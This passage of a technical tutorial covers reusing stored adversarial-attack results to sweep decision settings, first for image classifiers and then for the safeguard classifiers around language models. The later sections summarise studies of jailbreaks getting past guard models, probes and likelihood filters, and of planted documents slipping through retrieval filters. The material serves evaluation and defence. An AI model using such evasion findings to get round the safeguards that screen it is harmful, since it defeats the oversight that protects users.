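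They plot accuracy under attack against the share of clean images wrongly refused, with a separate curve for each perturbation budget, and mark their operating point at 10% clean refusals. Forced refusals count as correct in this plot.

The attack minimises the true class's score minus the highest wrong class's score. This objective doesn't include the threshold θ, and the published algorithm starts from the unaltered image with no random step. Rerunning it for each θ would therefore produce the same attacked images, so one run is enough to draw the whole curve.

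But these may not be the right images to store. The objective rewards a large gap between two scores, but θ is compared only with the top score, and SVM scores don't have to add up to 1. Suppose one candidate gives the true class −0.5 and a wrong class 0.2, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The attack chooses the first because its gap is 0.7 rather than 0.5. At θ = 0.5 the system refuses the first and accepts the second, so the sweep would miss a failure. The attack should instead maximise the highest wrong score directly and keep only candidates that the system gets wrong.

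Sotgiu and colleagues also report how often the system refused attacked images, which lets readers separate refusals from correct answers. Those rates don't measure how often an attacker could force refusals, because the attack was designed to avoid them. The accuracy figures are also doubtful, because this defence nearly always failed against Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack.

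## Which other settings can be swept from stored results

An operator can change other settings after training besides thresholds and detector cut-offs. Stored attack results stay valid for another setting if changing it never changes the attacker's best candidate for any input, which is the sweep condition given earlier. A few settings meet this condition exactly. For the others, stored results give a bound, or only a good starting point for a new attack.

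### Temperature and score offsets

The softmax function turns a network's logits into confidences. Some operators first divide all the logits by a number T, called the temperature. This makes the confidences more extreme if T is below 1 and more even if T is above 1. Operators usually do this so that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right closer to 90% of the time. Temperature never changes which class has the highest confidence, so the error under attack with no threshold is the same at every T.

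With two classes, changing the temperature changes the threshold for each point on the curve but leaves the points themselves the same. Going from a temperature of 1 to T raises the odds of each class, p/(1 − p), to the power 1/T, so the candidate with the highest wrong confidence stays the same. For example, a wrong confidence of 0.80 (odds of 4) at T = 1 becomes 0.67 (odds of 2) at T = 2. A threshold of 0.9 (odds of 9) at T = 1 accepts the same answers as a threshold of 0.75 (odds of 3) at T = 2.

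An operator can also add a constant to one class's logit, perhaps to make a spam filter label more emails as spam. Adding ln 3 to the spam logit triples the odds of spam for every email. A threshold of 0.9 on the new scores then accepts a "spam" answer if its old score was at least 0.75, but a "not spam" answer only if its old score was at least 0.96. The best candidate for each email stays the same, so the evaluator doesn't need a new attack. But the curve can change shape because the equivalent threshold on the old scores differs between the two answers. The offset can also correct some clean answers and make others wrong, so the evaluator should store the clean confidence in the true class for every input, including those the classifier got wrong.

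With three or more classes, the best candidate can change. Suppose an attack has found two candidates for one input:

| Candidate | Wrong class, T = 1 | True class, T = 1 | Third class, T = 1 | Wrong class, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

At T = 0.5, the softmax squares each confidence and rescales them to sum to 1. This raises the wrong-class confidence more for B, where both other classes have low confidence, than for A, where one of them has high confidence. An attack run at T = 1 stores A, so a sweep to T = 0.5 with a threshold of 0.88 would count the input as refused, although B would be accepted. An offset can also put B above A. Subtracting ln 2 from the third class's logit gives A a wrong-class confidence of 0.71 and B one of 0.74.

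The stored maximum still limits how far off a temperature sweep can be. Let M be an input's highest wrong confidence at T = 1, K the number of classes, R = (1 − M)/M and p = 1/T. For T below 1, the highest wrong confidence at the new temperature, $M_T$, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+R^{p}}\;\le\; M_T\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+(K-1)^{1-p}R^{p}}$$

The left side is the case where one rival has all the remaining confidence, and the right side is the case where the rivals share it equally. For T above 1, the two sides swap places. With two classes they are equal, which is the exact case above. With M = 0.70 and T = 0.5, the range is 0.84 to 0.92 for three classes and 0.84 to 0.98 for ten. If the range for an input doesn't contain the threshold, the evaluator can skip that input and attack only the others again. (If the attack was weak, only the lower limit is safe.)

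Rescaling each input's logits by a different amount can reorder candidates more drastically. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) standardises each input's logits to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Its example uses two sets of logits, (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (−2, 1, 1.1). An ordinary softmax gives the top class a confidence of 0.37 in the first set and 0.51 in the second. Standardisation reverses this order, with confidences of 0.72 and 0.49.

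### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

An operator with one model that is accurate on clean data and another that is robust can average their confidences. With weight α on the robust model, the mixture's confidence in class k is

$$f_k(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_k(x)+\alpha\,h_k(x)$$

where g is the accurate model and h the robust one. Changing α requires no training. The mixture's success rate on clean data also comes straight from the two models' stored clean confidences, at every α.

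The behaviour under attack is harder, because the best change against the mixture depends on both models and on α. But the robust model alone is enough for a bound. Suppose it classifies an altered input correctly, and let m be its margin, the confidence in the true class y minus the confidence in the strongest wrong class. For any wrong class k,

$$f_y-f_k=(1-\alpha)(g_y-g_k)+\alpha(h_y-h_k)\;\ge\;-(1-\alpha)+\alpha m$$

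The worst the accurate model can do is put all its confidence in class k, which makes $g_y-g_k$ equal to −1. The right-hand side is at least zero if

$$m\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

so the mixture stays correct whenever the robust model keeps this margin. (At exact equality, the true class could tie with a wrong one.) No margin can exceed 1, so without a threshold the bound is useful only for α of at least 1/2.

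At α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the robust model gives the true class 0.60 and a wrong class 0.30, the mixture gives them at worst 0.48 and 0.44, so it is still correct. If the robust model gives them 0.50 and 0.30, the mixture gives them at worst 0.40 and 0.44. The mixture is then wrong if the accurate model gives that wrong class a probability of 1, but it may be correct otherwise.

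The evaluator therefore runs one attack that minimises the robust model's margin, and stores the lowest margin reached for each input. The share of inputs whose lowest margin is at least (1 − α)/α is an estimated lower bound on the mixture's accuracy under attack. Suppose the classifier in the ten-digit example is the robust model, and its lowest margins on items 1 to 3 are 0.75, 0.39 and 0.17. Items 4 to 10 have negative lowest margins, because the attacker can get a wrong answer on each.

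| Weight α on the robust model | Margin required | Items that keep it | Lower bound on accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1, 2 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 0% |

A similar argument covers a mixture with a confidence threshold. If the mixture gives class k a confidence of at least t, the robust model must give it at least 1 − (1 − t)/α, because the accurate model contributes at most 1 − α. For t above 1/2, the mixture's failure rate is therefore at most the share of inputs on which the robust model's highest confidence in a wrong class reaches that level. At α = 0.8 and t = 0.9, the level is 0.875. Only items 8 and 9 reach it, so the failure rate is at most 20%. One maximum-confidence run on the robust model gives this bound for every α and every t above 1/2. The bound works even for some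 α below 1/2, because a high threshold can reject a wrong answer that only the accurate model favors.

Both bounds depend on the strength of the attack on the robust model. If the attack on item 2 stops at a margin of 0.39 when some other change would bring it down to 0.20, the 20% in the table for α = 0.8 is too high. The bound is guaranteed only if the margin is certified, meaning there is a proof that no change within the budget can lower it further. A direct attack on the mixture gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy. If that is close to the certified lower bound, little doubt remains about the true value.

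### A mixture in practice

Bai and colleagues use the margin condition to choose a mixture's settings. They noticed that robust models tend to be more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack. In their mixture, the accurate model can overrule the robust model only when the robust model is unsure. To widen the confidence gap between the robust model's right and wrong predictions, they standardise its logits, push the small ones towards zero, raise the result to a power and rescale it. They reduce the accurate model's output to its top class, with a confidence of 1.

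The three numbers for the transformation and α still have to be chosen. Bai and colleagues first attack the robust model on 1,000 images and store the logits at the lowest margin. AutoAttack normally doesn't return an altered image when the attack fails, so they modified two of its attacks to track the margin at every step. They then try 512 combinations of the three numbers on the stored logits. For each combination, they set α so that a chosen share β of the attacked images that the robust model classifies correctly keep the required margin. They keep the combination that lets the accurate model overrule the most mistakes the robust model makes on clean images. For CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the attack took about an hour on one graphics processor. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

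The table below gives the results in percent. β was 98.5% for the two CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Multiplying the robust model's accuracy under attack by β gives the accuracy the mixture should reach, based on the stored margins.

| Dataset | Clean, robust model | Clean, mixture | Under attack, robust model | Promised by stored margins | Under attack, mixture |
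|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27 | 95.19 | 71.07 | 70.0 | 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 83.08 | 42.67 | 42.0 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 78.92 | 81.48 | 59.56 | 59.0 | 58.50 |

On all three datasets, a direct attack on the mixture brought its accuracy slightly below the predicted figure. The 1,000 images may not represent the whole test set perfectly, but a likelier cause is that Bai and colleagues computed the stored changes before applying the transformation, which, like temperature, can reorder candidates. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by attacking the transformed model afresh. The share of the robust model's clean mistakes that were too confident for the accurate model to override rose from half with the stored changes to 66.7% with the new ones. The stored results were good enough to choose useful settings, but they made the trade-off between accuracy and robustness look better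 than it was.

Bai and colleagues also draw a curve for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using five values of β between 0 and 1. They mix two of four separately trained TRADES networks and report better compromises between accuracy and robustness than the four networks achieve individually. Each point on the curve requires no new training but apparently does require a new attack, because they say they evaluated all their mixtures with an adapted AutoAttack, though they don't repeat this when describing the curve.

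An attack on a mixture follows the gradient of a smoother substitute mixture, because the accurate model's output jumps from one class to another and so provides no gradient, and the transformation flattens the robust model's gradient in places. When Bai and colleagues left the transformation's flat parts in the gradient, the measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, and the gradient-free Square attack succeeded on 12 images where the gradient attacks had failed.

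The operator can replace the accurate model or change its temperature without affecting the margin bound, because the bound already covers the worst possible output from that model.

### Models that take a robustness setting as input

A single network can also be trained with the adjustment built in. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the network a number λ between 0 and 1 as a second input. Each training image comes with a randomly chosen λ, and the loss puts weight λ on the attacked version of the image and 1 − λ on the clean one. Small extra layers use λ to scale and shift the network's internal signals. The operator picks λ after training and can use values that never occurred in training.

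On SVHN, one such network had 94.43% accuracy on clean images and 62.16% under attack at its most robust setting, and 97.07% and 37.32% at its most accurate setting. An earlier version hardly responded to λ, with accuracy under attack staying between 61.8% and 62.6% for every λ from 0.1 to 1. Wang and colleagues traced this to the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages from the training data. Clean and attacked images have very different averages, so they fixed the problem by using one set of these layers for λ = 0 and another for all other values.

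*A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (Kundu, Pedram and colleagues, 2022) removes the extra layers. Its method, FLOAT, adds random noise to the network's weights when training on attacked images, and learns how strong the noise should be in each layer. It trains only the two extreme settings, and the operator reaches the ones in between by reducing the noise. On CIFAR-10, going from no noise to full noise lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.83% to 89.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 22.52% to 56.71%.

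These methods save training runs, but each λ makes the network a different function of the image. The network may give a wrong class 0.95 confidence on an image at λ = 1 but only 0.40 at λ = 0.2, where a candidate that the first attack discarded might work much better. Wang and colleagues therefore generated attacked images for each λ they tested. Images stored for one λ are still worth scoring at another, and they make good starting points for the new attack.

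Estimating results between two measured settings is also risky. FLOAT has two sets of normalisation layers too, and Kundu and colleagues found that robustness usually drops sharply where the network switches from one set to the other. At a setting of 0.2, switching at 0.5 instead of just above 0 raised clean accuracy by about 5 points and lowered accuracy under attack by about 12, on average over five datasets. A straight line drawn across the switch could therefore be off by many points.

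The main results in both papers come from attacks of only seven steps, so the accuracies under attack are probably too high. The networks are also old, and both papers report results without a confidence threshold. An evaluator who runs a maximum-confidence attack at each of six values of λ would get six complete threshold curves and could then choose λ and t together.

### The size of the attack

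The perturbation budget ε belongs to the threat model, so the operator doesn't control it. But readers often want results at other budgets, because the usual values are largely conventional. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) examined 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. They recommend plotting the error under attack against ε, which they call a robustness curve. The next table gives the errors they report for four CIFAR-10 networks, in percent. The last two methods train the network to keep inputs far from the boundaries between classes.

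| Budget | Adversarial training | Training with a robust loss | Large margins and adversarial training | Large margins for two measures of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38 | 43 | 42 | 54 |
| 4/255 | 68 | 57 | 63 | 74 |
| 8/255 | 92 | 73 | 84 | 91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at the smallest budget and the worst at the largest. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one has the lower error throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. A curve can also show whether a network has adapted too closely to its training budget. For two of their networks, the slope changed at about that budget, as if training had moved many inputs just beyond the reach of attacks of that size.

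One run of a minimum-distance attack gives the whole robustness curve. For each input, the attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error and stores its size, $d_n$. The error at any budget ε is then the share of inputs with $d_n\le\epsilon$. A weak attack stores distances that are too large, so the measured error can only be too low.

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) improves an attack of this kind called Fast Minimum-Norm. At each step, the attack checks whether the current image fools the network. If it does, the attack shrinks the budget by a few percent, and otherwise enlarges it by the same factor. It then moves the image in a direction that makes an error more likely and brings it back within the new budget. The adjustments shrink over time, so the budget settles close to the smallest that fools the network.

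On 128 CIFAR-10 images, one run of the tuned attack took 4.8 seconds and found a median distance of 0.053. Mura and colleagues compared this with APGD, which works at a fixed budget, by running APGD five times and halving the range of possible budgets for each image. That took 18.2 seconds and found a median of 0.054. These times exclude tuning the attack to the network, which took about 263 seconds for one combination of loss and optimiser. At these speeds, the time saved exceeds the tuning time only after about 2,500 images. Without tuning, however, the attack can overestimate robustness. On one network, the original attack measured an accuracy of 67.2% at a budget of 8/255, and the tuned version measured 63.8%.

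Fixed-budget attacks can still be the better choice. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) combined APGD, a fixed-budget attack, with a search for the smallest successful budget, and the combination ranked among the best minimum-distance attacks. No attack was the best on every image, so it also helps here to run several and keep the smallest distance for each input. An evaluator can add a new attack's results to the record later without rerunning the old attacks.

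### Filling a table of budgets and thresholds

The distances from these attacks apply only when there is no threshold, because a more confident error usually requires a larger change. To get distances for a threshold t above 1/2, the evaluator has to run the attack to search for the smallest change that gives a wrong class a confidence of at least t.

Write $d_n(t)$ for that distance and $M_n(\epsilon)$ for the highest wrong confidence within budget ε. Input n fails at budget ε and threshold t exactly when

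$$M_n(\epsilon)\ge t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d_n(t)\le\epsilon$$

A maximum-confidence attack run at one budget gives the failure rate at every threshold, while a minimum-distance attack run at one threshold gives the failure rate at every budget.

Suppose the highest wrong confidences so far for the ten digits were found with a budget of 0.03, and two more maximum-confidence runs use budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. The highest wrong confidences for items 1 to 3 stay below 0.5 at all three budgets.

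| Item | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Counting the scores that reach each threshold gives the failure rates:

| Budget | t = 0.6 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
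| 0.02 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Each maximum-confidence run covers every threshold at one budget, whereas a minimum-distance run would cover every budget at one threshold. Maximum-confidence runs therefore suit someone who needs three budgets and many thresholds, and minimum-distance runs suit someone who needs two thresholds and many budgets.

Working from the smallest budget upwards saves some effort, because a change that fits within 0.02 also fits within 0.03. The evaluator can start each run from the best images of the previous one and keep the previous score if the new one is lower. If a separate run at 0.03 reaches only 0.90 on item 9, the 0.93 from the run at 0.02 replaces it. Such a drop is also a sign that the attack missed the maximum at 0.03, since a larger budget can't lower the true maximum.

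Stored results can also be reused at smaller budgets. Shrinking a change of size 0.03 by a third gives a change of size 0.02, which takes one call to the model to score. The result is rarely the best at that budget, but it can serve as a starting point. If a candidate with a change of size d gets a confidence of c above 1/2 in a wrong class, the model fails at every budget from d upwards and every threshold up to c. The evaluator can combine candidates from both kinds of attack in one record and drop any candidate for which another has an equal or smaller change and an equal or higher wrong confidence.

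### Which settings need a new attack

| Setting | Retraining needed | New attack needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold above 1/2 | No | No | The candidate with the highest wrong confidence is best at every threshold |
| Temperature, two classes | No | No | Candidates keep their order, and only the threshold labels change |
| Score offset, two classes | No | No | Candidates keep their order, but each answer gets its own new threshold |
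| Temperature or score offset, three or more classes | No | Yes | The best candidate can change; for temperature, stored scores still give a range |
| Weight α in a mixture, bound only | No | No, after one run on the robust model | The bound assumes the worst possible output from the accurate model |
| Weight α in a mixture, measured rate | No | Yes, for each α | The best change depends on both models and on α |
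| Robustness setting that the model takes as input | No, after one special training run | Yes, for each value | Each value makes the model a different function |
| Weight on robustness in the training loss, as in TRADES | Yes | Yes | Each value produces a new network |
| Budget ε, one threshold | No | No, after one minimum-distance run | The smallest successful change settles every budget |
| Budget ε and threshold together | No | One run per budget or one per threshold | One run fills a single row or column of the table |

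## Sweeping the threshold of a language model's safeguard classifier

Companies also use thresholds in the filters they place around language models, but stored attack results are much less reliable there than for images. Developers train the language models behind chatbots to refuse dangerous prompts, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon, but a specially worded prompt, called a jailbreak, can often get around this training. Many developers therefore add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that scores each prompt or reply for harm. The system blocks anything that scores t or more.

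A lower threshold t is stricter, the reverse of a confidence threshold. Lowering t raises the clean refusal rate (the share of harmless inputs blocked) and reduces the failure rate (the share of attacks that get past the classifier and give the attacker the harmful result). The curve plots one rate against the other.

### The ideal number to store

Take a set of N harmful requests, and let s(x) be the classifier's score for prompt x. For request n, define

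$$L_n=\min_x\{\,s(x): x \text{ obtains the harmful result for request } n\,\},\qquad F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[L_n<t]$$

Recording the lowest classifier score for each request would give the exact failure rate at every threshold, as the lowest detector score does for an image classifier with a separate detector. The minimum covers only prompts that still work as attacks, because a prompt can easily score 0.01 by no longer asking for anything harmful.

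A search over text rarely finds $L_n$. An attack on an image can change a pixel by a thousandth and follow the gradient, but a prompt changes by whole words, and one new word can turn it into a different request. There is usually no perturbation budget either, so the attacker can use almost any wording, and a search can try only a tiny part of the possibilities. Each candidate is also slow to check, because the model has to write a reply and a grader (usually another language model) has to judge whether the reply is harmful.

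Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, show how many successful attacks a search can miss. They tested seven safeguards around two openly available models, using 100 harmful requests. One was a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. An attack that tried a median of 720 candidates per request got a harmful result past it in 3% of attempts. A different kind of attack tried only 24 and succeeded in 19%. The guard model gives a verdict instead of a score, but relying on the longer search alone would have been just as misleading for a scored classifier.

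The grading also adds errors. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their grader the same replies twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

An evaluator may need to store more than one score for each reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards at the AI company Anthropic that rescore a reply after each token (a word or part of a word) and stop it when the score passes the threshold. A higher threshold therefore lets the attacker read more of the reply before it stops. In one test, the system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, but in 117 cases the text that had already appeared was harmful. To sweep the threshold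 of such a classifier, the evaluator has to store the score at every token and judge the visible part of the reply at each threshold.

### What a fixed collection measures

Since evaluators cannot obtain $L_n$, they usually score a fixed collection of attack prompts and sweep the threshold over those scores. The resulting curve correctly gives the share of those prompts that pass at each threshold, but an attacker who writes new prompts may succeed much more often.

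The result depends heavily on which kinds of attack are in the collection. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of each scored safeguard to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, then tested three classes of harmful prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each of three safeguards blocked on Vicuna-7B, one of the models. The likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the probe uses the protected model's internal signals.

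| Safeguard | Fluent attack prompts | Attack prompts with an unnatural string of text | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Probe, middle layer | 0 | 22 | 89 |
| Guard model | 96 | 98 | 98 |

At one threshold, the likelihood filter stops every attack prompt with an unnatural string and no fluent ones. If a collection had 90 prompts with unnatural strings and 10 fluent ones, 10% would pass, but 90% would pass if the numbers were reversed. Neither figure reflects a real attacker's success rate, because the attacker would use only fluent prompts. An evaluator should therefore draw a separate curve for each attack class, plus a bundled curve that uses the lowest score among the working prompts for each request.

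A classifier can also look good by blocking prompts that would have failed anyway. On the other model, Llama-2, the same type of probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. But attacks succeeded on almost the same prompts as they did with no safeguard, so most of the prompts the probe blocked would have failed without it.

Sharma and colleagues checked for this by running the same prompts with and without safeguards. They had invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimate that about 183 took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They then reran a random 10% of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the reply had at least half as much relevant detail as a model with no safety training would typically give.

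| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.5% |

Even with no protection, about five in six prompts failed. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because people had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. If we count only the prompts that worked without protection, and assume that these include every prompt that beat the full system, the success rate against the full system is about 3% instead of 0.5%. That is still a large reduction.

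### Prompts collected against a live threshold

Many attack collections come from people or programs trying to get past a working system. These attackers often see only whether the system blocked a prompt, and they have little reason to continue once one has passed. The stored scores can therefore cluster just on the successful side of the threshold, as with image attacks that stop at the first misclassification.

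Suppose attackers work on five requests while the live threshold is 0.70, and stop at the first success on each. The last column of the table gives the lowest score of any working prompt a longer search would have found. All scores are invented.

| Request | Stored score | Lowest score after a longer search |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.69 | 0.67 |
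| E | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Sweeping the two columns gives very different failure rates:

| Threshold | From stored scores | After a longer search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 60% |

According to the stored scores, lowering t from 0.70 to 0.60 stops every attack. But if the operator made that change, the attackers would search again and get through on four of the five requests.

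The collection of successful prompts is also misleading at looser thresholds. At t = 0.80 all five stored prompts still pass, but attackers might now succeed on requests where they failed at 0.70, and the collection omits those requests. Adding the blocked prompts helps only if the evaluator runs them on the unprotected model to see which ones would have worked.

The payments in Sharma and colleagues' programme gave attackers a similar reason to stop. The programme paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten questions the attacker got the model to answer with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that, because an answer counted as soon as it reached that level, attackers might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

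But scores don't always gather at the threshold. The probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna-7B had a threshold of −5.2, and the highest score among 300 attack prompts was −10.5. Their search only had to get below −5.2, but it started from fluent prompts that already worked on the unprotected model, and such prompts apparently got low scores from the probe anyway. The stored scores are therefore worth plotting before the sweep. If most are just below the live threshold, the curve at stricter thresholds shouldn't be trusted.

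An evaluator who controls the collection can reduce the bias by showing attackers the score and paying them more for lower scores. The evaluator can also collect prompts at the strictest threshold the operator might use, because any prompt that passes there also passes at every looser threshold. This approach may still miss requests that only a looser threshold would let through, so the evaluator also has to rerun the attack at the threshold the operator chooses.

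### Two published evaluations at fixed refusal rates

The prototype that people attacked in Sharma and colleagues' programme was too strict for normal use, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They then built a version for chemical weapons and did sweep its thresholds. Since it has one threshold for prompts and another for replies, they tried combinations of the two. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits on harmless prompts:

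- at most 0.5 percentage points more blocked than without the classifiers, on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use
- at most 5% blocked on single prompts from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more blocked on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

At the chosen thresholds, the success rate of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

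The prototype and this version are different classifiers for different topics, and their tests used different prompts and different standards for a harmful reply. Their attack success rates, 0.5% and nearly 5%, are therefore not the strict and lenient ends of one curve. The choice of prompts and standards seems to matter a great deal. With safety training alone, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time in the first test and 86% in the second, although both used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

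Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the prototype's original topics. The resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the stored attacks succeeded against it than against the prototype, so it looks better on both measures. However, people had written those attacks to beat the prototype, so Sharma and colleagues warn that the results may not be fully representative.

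In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compare detectors that are each set to block the same share of harmless inputs. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from 2023. They trained one detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged, and retrained another every week using its own past verdicts as labels. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks each detector missed.

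| Detector | Missed, 1% of harmless inputs blocked | Missed, 0.1% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Retrained weekly | 0.2 | 0.3 |

When the threshold is set to block a tenth as many harmless inputs, the fixed detector's misses double, but the retrained detector's hardly change. An operator who needs very few false alarms would therefore gain more from retraining than the 1% column suggests.

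At the 1% rate, PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1%. Active monitoring, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful requests, missed 4.1%, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it counts only jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply. Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts.

These low miss rates apply to attackers who don't adapt to the detector, as Piet and colleagues state in their threat model. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, because about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts insert different harmful requests into the same 76 jailbreaks. Even without such adaptation, the fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months as new jailbreaks became popular.

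The retrained detector also did badly on two classes of automated attack that weren't in the collection. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 10% of one class and 14% of the other, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%. Sweeping the threshold on the original collection could not have revealed this weakness.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

A classifier can rank attacks above harmless inputs fairly well and still let nearly all the attacks through. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports this in filters for systems that look up documents before answering a question. An attacker can plant false documents in the collection the system searches, and the filter is supposed to remove them. Like safeguard classifiers, these filters use a score and a threshold, though they screen documents instead of prompts or replies.

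The researchers' own filter caught every planted document in a medical test. They then altered those documents so that their length no longer gave them away. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the filter missed 98.6% of the planted documents at the threshold it used. At a threshold that blocked 5% of harmless documents, it would have missed 32.1%.

The original threshold blocked almost no harmless documents after the change, so there was plenty of room to lower it. A sweep would have made this clear, but the area under the curve did not show it. A different type of model with the same input features still caught every planted document, so the problem came from how this filter had learned to score them. A better threshold also wouldn't have been enough against a determined attacker. In another test, an attack that searched against the filter got 97.7% of its documents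 through.

Moving the threshold doesn't help if the ranking has failed too. Kumar and Sahaym also tested another filter, RAGuard, after removing a telltale pattern from the documents in a published attack. Its area under the curve fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. At a threshold that blocked 5% of harmless documents, its miss rate was 79.6%. Readers can distinguish a badly placed threshold from a failed ranking if an evaluation reports the miss rate both at the threshold in use and at a fixed rate of harmless inputs blocked. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 didn't report the rate of harmless documents blocked at the threshold in use.

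The probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study similarly ranked prompts well but made poor decisions at its threshold. Its area was 0.933 on plain harmful and harmless requests, but it blocked none of the 300 attack prompts. In this case the area was calculated from prompts that nobody had altered to evade the probe, so it didn't measure how well the probe detects attacks. The probe also blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the main test, at a threshold meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions.

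### When a fixed collection is worth sweeping

The best argument for a fixed collection is that it saves computation. Alotaibi and Ahmed's larger attack evaluated about 1.73 million candidates to produce 2,400 final prompts. After storing those prompts and grading the unprotected model's replies to them once, an evaluator can draw a curve for a new prompt classifier by scoring only the 2,400 prompts and the harmless inputs.

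A fixed collection also makes comparisons more repeatable. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times on an unprotected model, the requests that succeeded varied from run to run, with an average correlation between runs of only 0.62. If an evaluator runs a new attack on each version of a classifier, some of the difference between versions will therefore be due to chance. Using the same stored prompts for both versions removes this source of noise.

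The comparison is most reliable for detecting new weaknesses. If a working prompt that the old version blocked now passes, the new version has a definite fault. Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests because a system can improve overall while getting worse against one type of jailbreak. The evaluator should compare the versions at thresholds that block the same share of harmless inputs.

An apparent improvement is weaker evidence, because the new version may only be better at blocking prompts written for the old one. Stored prompts can also greatly understate the failure rate, even when some of them come from attacks on the classifier itself. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the stored set had 800 prompts, including 100 from an attack designed to beat the guard model, and only 1.4% of the 800 obtained a harmful result past it. The new kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time, more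 than ten times as often.

A collection can also be too easy to help choose a threshold. If every attack scores near 1 and every harmless input near 0, all the thresholds in between give the same perfect result. Kumar and Sahaym compared three rules for setting their filter's threshold, and in 12 of 26 tests all three rules made the same decision on every document, though in five of those tests two of the rules were the same by definition. They recommend reporting how many distinct scores a filter produces, so that readers can see whether the choice of threshold had any effect.

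## Choosing a threshold and checking that it still holds in use

An operator usually chooses a threshold by starting from the clean refusal rate, because it can be measured without an attack. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what share r of clean inputs the classifier may refuse.
2. Score n clean inputs that played no part in training, and sort the confidences from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply r by n + 1, round down, and set t to the score at that position.
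4. Freeze t, then measure the success, refusal and failure rates on different inputs.

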